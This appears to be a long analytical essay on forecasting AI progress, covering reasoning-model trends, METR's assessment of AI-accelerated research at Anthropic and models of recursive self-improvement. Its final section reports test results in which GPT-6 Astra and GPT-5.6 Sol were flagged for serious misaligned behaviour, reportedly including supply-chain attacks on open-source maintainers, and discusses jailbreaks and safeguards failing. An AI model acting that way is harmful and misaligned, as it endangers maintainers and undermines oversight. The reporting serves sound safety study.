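In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the developer gives a pretrained model hard problems with checkable answers and rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024.

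Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected lines to the best scores on its index. The slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with the bend on 8 April 2024. The 90% range for the ratio of the slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, so it is fairly well established that progress sped up, but not by how much. Reasoning models seem an awkward explanation for the change, because the range for the date of the bend, March 2023 to August 2024, ends just before o1-preview came out.

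The awkwardness probably comes from making the two lines meet. Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. Two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the index, the latest fits put the jump at nearly 5 points in September 2024, with reasoning models then gaining 14 points a year and the others 6. Extended backwards, the steeper line meets the other in February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A curve that cannot jump has to start bending early to reach the higher level in time.

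The fourth measure, WeirdML, weakly supports the same explanation. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training for, and it showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for it, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The data also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the longer reasoning that came with it, because the two arrived within months of each other.

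Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* describes a forecast of this bend, in which Erdil predicted that progress would accelerate in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, while leading companies spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Because results improved steadily with more of this training, and it was still cheap, developers could scale it up by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made much the same argument in January 2025.

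Both forecasts were right, and their reasoning was better than extending the trend of the older models. That trend gives an index of about 141 for December 2025, when the best model scored 155. But both forecasts were made after o1 had appeared and the index had already jumped, so they predicted how far a new method would go once it existed. OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023, so its staff were better placed than anyone outside to foresee the change in trend.

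### The slowdown that was due in 2026

The same mechanism implied that the fast growth would end. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as it had on o1 four months earlier. That pace cannot continue once reasoning training takes up a large share of total training compute, because it can then grow only as fast as the total.

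R1's reasoning training took about 6·10^23 operations, while the largest training runs took more than 10^26. If a developer started from R1's level and multiplied its reasoning compute tenfold every four months, it would take about 11 months to catch up with total training compute, which was growing fourfold a year. Growth in reasoning compute would then fall from a thousandfold a year to fourfold. If performance rises with the logarithm of this compute, as OpenAI's published curves suggest, the resulting gains would come about five times more slowly. Epoch AI expected reasoning compute to catch up by about 2026 and thought that progress might slow afterwards. It also said that progress could slow earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems, or could continue if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains.

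Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic. Using OpenAI's data, he found that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times the compute to match the improvement a finished model gets from 100 times as much reasoning. Further gains would therefore have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which increases the compute needed for every answer. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learns something from every token in pretraining, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt at a long task may run to a million tokens and provide only one piece of feedback, success or failure. A model therefore learns less from each unit of compute as tasks get longer.

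A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that if reinforcement learning was merely catching up with pretraining, the acceleration in METR's trend was a one-time gain that would leave the long-run trend less than a year ahead of schedule. The commenter thought the catching up was almost complete for Grok 4. The sigmoid model of Ge and colleagues, which has separate curves for base ability and reasoning, also implied a slowdown from mid-2026.

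The data for the first half of 2026 do not show a slowdown. In the index scores Epoch AI published in September, a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to the end of 2025 reaches 161 in June 2026. If progress had returned to its old pace of 6 points a year in January, the index would have stood at about 158. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 162.5, with a 90% range of 159 to 166. The straight line was slightly too low, and the forecast of a full return to the old pace was clearly worse.

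No model beat that score before mid-August, when the fitted trend stood at 164.5. Two months without a record is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the lower end of Epoch AI's prediction range was still 161. By contrast, Amodei, who sees Anthropic's unreleased models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically" fast since roughly the summer.

It isn't clear which part of the slowdown argument failed. The relevant quantities could be measured, but developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether reasoning training has reached its limit. If it hasn't, the slowdown may still come; if it has, larger pretraining runs, longer reasoning or better algorithms have made up the difference. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the original gain from o1 mainly to an algorithmic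 innovation rather than a large increase in training compute. On that view, a ceiling on compute matters less.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the new model represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic calculated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold if the break in the trend was placed at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it was placed at Opus 4.6. The estimates differ so much because the second depends almost entirely on the new model.

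Todd considered four explanations for the jump in Mythos's time horizon: a fluke or a case of catching up, an unusually large training run, a lasting gain in general skills as an agent, and faster research thanks to AI. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. Training a model that much larger on the same amount of text would take five times the compute, which by Whitfill and colleagues' formula would lengthen the horizon 2.1-fold. Using five times the text as well would take 25 times the compute and lengthen the horizon 4.3-fold. Todd estimated Mythos's horizon at about 40 hours, roughly three times that of Opus 4.6, so size alone could explain the jump. But price is a poor guide to size, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research whose details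 it kept secret.

Epoch AI's scores are consistent with Anthropic catching up to the industry. Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry trend in November 2025, and by June Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it. Between those two models, Anthropic's scores rose at a rate of 23 points a year, while the industry's best scores stayed close to their earlier trend. A forecaster who looked only at Anthropic would have seen a sharp upward bend, much of which was one company closing a gap.

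Epoch AI's data doesn't include Mythos. Outsiders estimate its score at about 161, a month or two ahead of the trend, but a commenter on Todd's essay points out that they converted this number from Anthropic's own scores, so it can't be used to check those scores independently.

The size of the jump probably depends on the choice of tests, as Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more programming and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its benchmarks, but evidence from outside them makes it unlikely that this explains the whole jump. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of that rise may be due to more people looking, but the flaws they found were real.

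The best explanation so far is that a company that had been behind did a larger-than-usual training run, with better methods playing some part. If a new trend had begun, the next record-holders would have been well above the line through 2025, but up to June they were only 2 or 3 points above it. In November, METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but that assessment concerns later models and raises the separate question of how much AI now contributes to the research.

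### Restraint as an input

Companies can also decide to use less compute than they have. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

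The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run to delay dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not postpone its research, so its staff can keep improving algorithms and running experiments, then start the run in January with a better method. If every input had stopped for six weeks, the delay would have been about six weeks.

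Lifland's model gives a larger effect for a much shorter wait. Amodei also said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In Lifland's model, if the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with every model, but it stays modest because researchers continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

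These figures all come from one model. The capability trend can't confirm them, because a full six-week delay would lower Epoch AI's index by only 1.6 points, and the index's prediction range for December is about 10 points wide. If rivals didn't pause, the industry's best score might not fall at all. Ignoring a pause this short therefore barely affects the accuracy of a straight-line forecast, but ignoring one of a year or more would make the forecast unreliable.

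### Known limits and unknown methods

Reinforcement learning made the index rise faster in 2024 and was expected to make it rise more slowly in 2026. Forecasting the slowdown required only arithmetic about an existing method. To predict the acceleration before o1, an outsider would have had to know that researchers were about to make reasoning work. The record temperature for superconductors was similarly hard to predict, because the expected ceiling applied only to the kinds of material that physicists already knew.

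Straight-line extrapolation implicitly assumes that new training methods will keep arriving at a similar rate and help as much as earlier ones did, because the past progress it extends includes the gains from those earlier methods. A forecast based on the limits of current methods assumes that no new ones will arrive, so it is likely to be too low if discoveries continue, even if every number in it is correct.

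A forecaster who is unsure whether there will be another discovery like reasoning should give a forecast for each case, not just the average. If known methods would yield 6 points a year and another discovery would raise this to 14, an even chance of each gives an average of 10 points a year, which neither case would produce. Someone preparing for dangerous capabilities needs to know that the rate could reach 14.

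The best time to forecast from causes is just after a discovery, when the method works, gains rise steadily with compute, and developers still use little compute on it. Reasoning training was at that stage in January 2025. The largest training runs used about 170 times as much compute as R1's reasoning training, which showed roughly how much room was left. Limits on power and chips can be forecast further ahead, because a power plant takes years to build and every current method needs electricity. These limits restrict how much compute developers can use, but not how much capability a new method will get from it.

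## AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now do part of the research that produces new training methods. Whitfill and colleagues left this out of their forecast. If better AI speeds up that research, each improvement helps produce the next, and forecasters have a reason to expect the trend to bend upward even without another discovery as important as reasoning.

### When the feedback grows and when it fades

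Let A stand for software quality, meaning the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and E for research effort. Written as a growth rate, the equation that Whitfill and colleagues borrowed from economics is

g = k·E^λ·A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of A and k is a constant. As before, λ sets how much effort helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and better software supplies proportionally more effort. E is then proportional to A, so

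g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which changes the time the next doubling takes:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20 years |

With a difference of +0.2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in 7.7 years, so it must stop applying before then. *AI 2027* has a time-horizon curve of the same shape, but it assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the equation, the shortening follows from λ and β, which researchers could in principle measure.

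Research takes compute as well as labour. A standard assumption, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

E = L^a·C^(1−a)

where L is labour, C is compute for experiments, and a sets how much labour matters relative to compute. AI adds labour but does not by itself add chips. If C stays fixed, effort rises only as A^a, so growth speeds up only if a·λ is larger than β. Take λ = 1 and β = 0.8. If compute kept pace with labour, the difference would be +0.2. With fixed compute and a = 0.5, it is −0.3, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

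Developers keep buying compute, so the feedback can raise the pace of progress to a new, constant level. Suppose compute for experiments doubles twice a year and the human staff doubles once. Without help from AI, research effort doubles 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times a year. Software progress settles at the pace where the extra effort offsets the growing difficulty, which is 1.5/0.8 = 1.9 doublings a year. If AI multiplies labour in proportion to the software level, A, effort gains another half-doubling for every doubling of A. The new pace of software progress, g, satisfies 0.8·g = 1.5 + 0.5·g, so g is 5 doublings a year. Training compute adds two doublings a year in both cases, so total progress rises from 3.9 to 7 doublings a year, 1.8 times the old pace.

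These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured λ, β or a precisely. But they show that AI could nearly double the pace of progress without causing an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is far more capable than people.

Cobb-Douglas may also overstate the effect of extra labour, since it assumes that more labour always helps somewhat. If every idea needs a week on a full cluster of chips, more labour adds almost nothing once the cluster is busy, and faster researchers would barely change the trend.

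### Two models that give dates

The AI Futures Project has built this loop into a forecast called the AI Futures Model. Its inputs include the growth of compute and human staff, the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of capability, and "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running. It uses these to calculate when a company will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

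The original model used METR's time horizons to set the capability required for an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a serious weakness, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added a method they prefer, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

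The doubling time is the least reliable number in this calculation. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months, which would put the Automated Coder's arrival in November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

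The full model adds the feedback. In it, AI can eventually do every coding task, and progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. In the August version, a developer must also train a new model before benefiting from a better algorithm, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model in February 2026. It has 8 parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates. AI takes over a share f of the work and people concentrate on the rest, which multiplies their labour by 1/(1 − f). The gain is twofold when AI does half the work, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The share never reaches 100%, so people always limit the speed of research to some extent. This is a large part of why Kwa's model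 gives later dates than the AI Futures Model.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts changed substantially during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved it only slightly earlier.

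Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts most in November, after METR reported on Anthropic. That report moved their forecasts more than the previous several months of public models had. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder because a company would have to prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down substantially.

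### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the team saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems.

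The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. After also weighing the confidential evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

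The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests two reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its scores are the better guide. A third possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up with the industry, which raises one company's pace but not the whole field's.

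METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

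METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers advance faster. Outsiders therefore cannot check the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

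Two other facts affect how much to trust METR's judgement. METR had meant to examine how much of Anthropic's compute goes to safety work and how much to capabilities work, but Anthropic called this off before METR had a finding. One member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

By the summer, Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's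 Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations' agreement adds only a little support, because both worked from much the same internal data.

### The case for doubt from public models

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the released models fit a single jump at Mythos with the same rate of progress before and after it, so an outsider who sees only those models could reasonably deny that progress had accelerated. He thinks the unreleased models rule out the single-jump explanation, and that adding the latest ones raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

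dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways to see how much the trend lines influence a reader. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. This version leaves out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, and dprkay already expected a jump. But it matters for forecasts. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. With a jump and a slope of 1.63, the index would rise by about 25 points in the next year instead of 29.

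Mythos was probably a much larger model than its predecessors, which could explain a jump at that point without AI speeding up research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute over the whole period, but a company can save up compute for one large run. The rise in slope after the jump is therefore better evidence that AI is speeding up research than the total gain since October 2025 is. However, that rise is based on only a few months of models, some of which are unreleased and apparently early versions of others.

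### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates by how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software has to account for the whole speedup in AI progress. At Whitfill and colleagues' growth rates, compute contributes 2 doublings a year and software 1.8. To double the total of 3.8, software must reach 5.6 doublings a year, about three times its old pace. Cotra puts this multiple at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

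The next step is from software to labour. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, effort is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling effort takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9. With Whitfill and colleagues' growth rates, the same steps give:

| Speedup of overall progress | Speedup of software progress | Gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
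| 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6-fold |
| 2-fold | 3.1-fold | 10-fold |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more labour just to keep up the new pace. After allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates a gain of roughly tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. The gain is in speed, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers would help less, because they would get in each other's way.

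Small changes in the assumptions considerably change the amount of labour needed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested an exponent of 0.55 for labour instead of 0.5, in which case tripling the effort takes 7.4 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes 39 times. The result is just as sensitive to the allowance for ideas getting harder to find. With the illustrative values used earlier (λ = 1, β = 0.8, a = 0.5), keeping software progress at twice its old pace takes 4 times the labour at the start, 9.5 times after five months and 32 times after a year. With these values, if AI had caused the whole acceleration since October 2025, the gain in labour today would have to be far more than tenfold. Either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than these values assume or, as METR believes, other causes produced much of the acceleration in the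 early months.

Cotra notes that the result matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a twelvefold gain from internal models. Such reports are weak support. In a 2025 METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

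Kwa's analysis of how much code Anthropic's staff produce is a better check because it starts from a measured quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, the staff merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a labour multiplier of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

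This result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers shift their time to whatever is holding them up and spend only about 17% of it on coding. AI would then have to make coding 23 times faster to produce 8 times the code, and the overall gain is a factor of 2.7. If code substitutes well, researchers spend 83% of their time on coding, so AI would only have to make it 4.8 times faster to produce the same amount, and the overall gain is a factor of 2.9.

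The square-root rule also applies to earlier quarters, and reversing Cotra's steps converts each gain in labour into a speedup of progress as a whole:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Gain in labour | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Early 2026 | 5.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Spring 2026 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold |

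These speedups are far below 1.9, although they cover most of the same period. They leave out AI's contribution to work besides coding, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Code output was also still rising, so the gain by October was probably larger. But METR's 1.9 is an average since October 2025. If the speedup was only 1.1 to 1.3 in the first half of that period, it must have been well above 2 in the second half for AI's help with coding to explain the average.

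The estimated gains from coding may be too high. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the improvement in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality. When developers in METR's experiment were allowed to use AI, they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks as they did without it. Adjusting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimated gain from 2.8 to 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, real output has grown only about 2.5-fold, which would mean a gain of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5.

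For uplift to rise from 2.5 in spring to 10 in October, uplift minus one would have to grow sixfold in about five months, doubling every two months. Anthropic's surveys show the same rate before any correction, but it is much faster than the five-month doubling time Kokotajlo assumed. An uplift of 10 is possible if AI also helps greatly with work other than coding, but the public measurements fit an uplift of 3 to 6 better, which corresponds to a speedup of 1.3 to 1.7.

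### Forecasts made before the result

The mechanism correctly predicted that progress would accelerate. Forecasters had argued for years that AI would speed up AI research, and the AI Futures Model included this effect before METR measured it. A straight line through Anthropic's scores up to October 2025 predicted no acceleration.

Most forecasters expected a smaller bend. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. For the year to October 2026, the straight line gives a rise of about 15 points on Anthropic's index, and Greenblatt's range gives 18 to 20. METR estimates the slope at 29 points a year, with a lower confidence bound of 23. Greenblatt's forecast was closer than the straight line but still much too low.

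This verdict depends on a single company's index. If the speedup was 1.4, as METR found with all developers included, and AI caused 80% of it, then AI made progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. The code figures also support his estimate. If the narrower measurements are accurate, he got the size about right.

The timing in *AI 2027* was closer. METR's estimates imply that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and Lifland and colleagues say the scenario reached that level five months later. That is a small error for a scenario published a year and a half before the measurement. But for most of 2026 the same group had concluded that progress was slower than in the scenario, and they moved their forecasts back toward it only after METR's report. Because they had partly abandoned an accurate forecast, it's hard to credit the model with predicting the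 date. No forecaster in this comparison had predicted that Anthropic's trend would change in October 2025.

In April, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that AI was well short of producing a lasting doubling in the pace of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that by late September, Anthropic gave a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and he thinks anyone following these numbers should not have been surprised in November. By then, though, the numbers were no longer forecasts but measurements of an acceleration that had already begun.

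Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised his probability from about 15% to just under 30%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least 60% in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Both had access to essentially the same public evidence in spring 2026, so the twofold difference mostly reflects how they interpret it.

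### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if the feedback is above the threshold, and a higher speed alone does not show that it is. Davidson (2026) examines this in *Updates from METR report* by splitting the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better models.

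He updated most on the first stage. A moderate rise in the capabilities index came with a large rise in useful labour, so each further improvement in the models may add more labour than he had assumed. In the feedback model, labour would then grow more than proportionally with A, which lowers the threshold.

Davidson's view of the second stage changed less. Progress roughly doubled without any acceleration in compute, which counts against the strict view that compute already limits research too tightly for faster labour to make much difference. Compute could still become the limit at higher speeds, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers could discover them only as fast as training runs grow. METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

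The evidence on the third stage depends on what caused the acceleration. If part of it came from methods that worked unusually well, such as reinforcement learning, a given amount of effort produced more progress than expected. If almost all of it came from extra AI labour, the results are much weaker evidence about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Anyone who doubts that AI increased labour so much therefore has reason to update more on the third stage, because something else must explain the faster progress.

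Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion may or may not follow. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks the world could not handle.

Measuring the pace again in a year would help show whether the feedback is above its threshold. If it is below, the pace should level off, as it did at 1.8 times the old rate in the worked example. If it is above, the pace should keep rising even if compute grows no faster. But with a confidence interval as wide as METR's, from 1.5 to 2.8, a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 could easily be noise. Directly measuring how much labour each new model adds, and how much progress that labour brings when compute is fixed, could give an answer sooner. Anthropic has some of this data, but competitors could use it too, which is the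 reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

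## Trends in dangerous behaviour and harm

Faster progress in capability does not always bring a matching rise in danger. Harm depends on what a model can do, but also on what it tends to do, how often people use it and which safeguards stand in the way. The expected number of harmful events in a year is roughly

H = N·q·c·s

Here N is the number of tasks people give the model, q is the share of those tasks in which it attempts something harmful, c is the chance that an attempt would succeed if nothing stopped it, and s is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it.

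If all four factors double in a year, harm grows sixteenfold, while a forecaster who tracked only ability would expect it to double. Harm can also start growing faster while ability keeps to its trend. Suppose N, q and c double every year while better safeguards halve s. Harm then grows fourfold a year, but once the safeguards stop improving, it grows eightfold a year. And if a safeguard fails once models reach a certain level of ability, harm can jump at that point, as the Atlantic speed record did once aeroplanes could fly far enough.

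In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was better at exploiting security flaws than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was flagged less often for serious misaligned behaviour. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success at finding and exploiting flaws in real systems rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. OpenAI also simulated about 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's checks flagged 34 cases of more serious misaligned behaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol.

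Multiplying the changes gives a rough estimate of the change in q·c, which about doubled on the easy challenges and hardly changed on the medium and hard ones. This is only an illustration, because the flags come from coding work and a model may behave differently in a cyberattack. The safeguards also changed. OpenAI reports that Astra is much harder to "jailbreak", or talk out of its restrictions. But if people gave Astra twice as many tasks, that would be enough to cancel the fall in flagged behaviour.

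The formula also treats the factors as independent, which they may not be. A model that is better at hacking may be better at getting past safeguards, and its reputation may attract more attackers. Harm would then grow faster than the separate trends suggest.

### Rare behaviour at scale

Use is the easiest factor to forecast. If a behaviour has probability p on each query, and queries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is

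P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per query, this gives:

| Queries | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model fails at a constant rate, the expected number of failures rises in a straight line with the number of queries, but someone waiting for the first failure would see a long quiet period and then a sudden problem. Ordinary testing gives little warning. If a developer tries 1,000 queries and sees no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean three million failures a day at a billion daily queries.

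In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring the probability that each query produces the behaviour, rather than recording whether it did so once. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they differ greatly between queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

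Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = A·n^(−g)

where A and g are constants, which they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a big sample. The left side is the same transformation that straightened all-or-nothing scores, with more queries in place of more compute.

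Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is this probability, −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance and the worst in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance. Extending the logarithm of the probability in a straight line would instead give 1% and then 100%.

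The researchers generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the worst, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

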